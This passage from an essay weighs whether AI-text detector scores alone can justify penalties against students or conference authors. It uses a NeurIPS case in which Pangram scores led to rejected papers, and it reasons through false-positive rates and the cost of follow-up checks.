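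Their other objections are harder to answer. Today's students may pick up habits from the machine prose they read, and no one can tell from a detector's score whether a student's use of AI was allowed.

A more general objection is that no one should be condemned on statistics alone. In a well-known puzzle, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody knows which one took no part. Any prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people feel that this isn't enough to convict him. A detector's flag is different because it depends on the accused student's own text. It is closer to a DNA match, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some American appeals courts have upheld convictions based almost entirely on one. But the odds in one of those cases were a quintillion to one, and learning to write more formally can change a detector's result but not a person's DNA.

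The NeurIPS position-paper track is a real case of decisions based on detector scores alone. The track allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The organisers ran Pangram on 969 submissions in sections of about 100 words and scored each paper by the share of sections flagged. They rejected 178 papers, with no normal right of appeal.

| Papers rejected | Pangram score | Other evidence |
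|---|---|---|
| 77 | At least 90% | None |
| 79 | At least 80% | An author had another rejected paper, or several solo papers with at least one scoring this high |
| 22 | At least 50% | Authors had denied using AI or made no declaration |

Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% and could keep their place if their authors provided a version history showing the paper before and after AI edits. Authors who hadn't known they would need a version history may not have kept one.

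The 77 papers rejected on score alone were very probably full of machine wording. Pangram gave none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference a score of 50% or higher. That sample alone is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of 1.9%, at which 18 of the 77 rejections could be wrongful. But the same version wrongly flagged only one of Nakajima and Mizuno's 5,000 human abstracts. Even at 0.11%, the upper end of their margin of error, only about one of the 77 rejections would be wrongful.

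It is less certain that the authors broke the rule. The organisers tested permitted edits on ten passages and Pangram flagged none, but ten passages are too few to rule out an error rate of around 25%. In another test, a later version of Pangram flagged 55% of student essays after a model had made minor corrections. If Pangram misjudges an author's style, it will probably do so in all of that author's papers, so for the 79 papers in the middle row, one rejection is weak support for another.

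A very accurate detector could therefore justify a penalty by itself under the decision rule, if the university's policy banned all machine wording and the university had measured the detector's errors on current work by similar students. Even when a flag meets the threshold, it makes sense to gather more evidence if that takes little time. Suppose flags are right 99% of the time, and a 15-minute conversation would reveal half of the mistakes without clearing anyone who cheated. The university would need 200 conversations, or 50 hours, to prevent one wrongful finding. That time is well spent if the finding could end a student's degree, but it is harder to justify for a conference with hundreds of flagged papers, whose authors can submit their work elsewhere.
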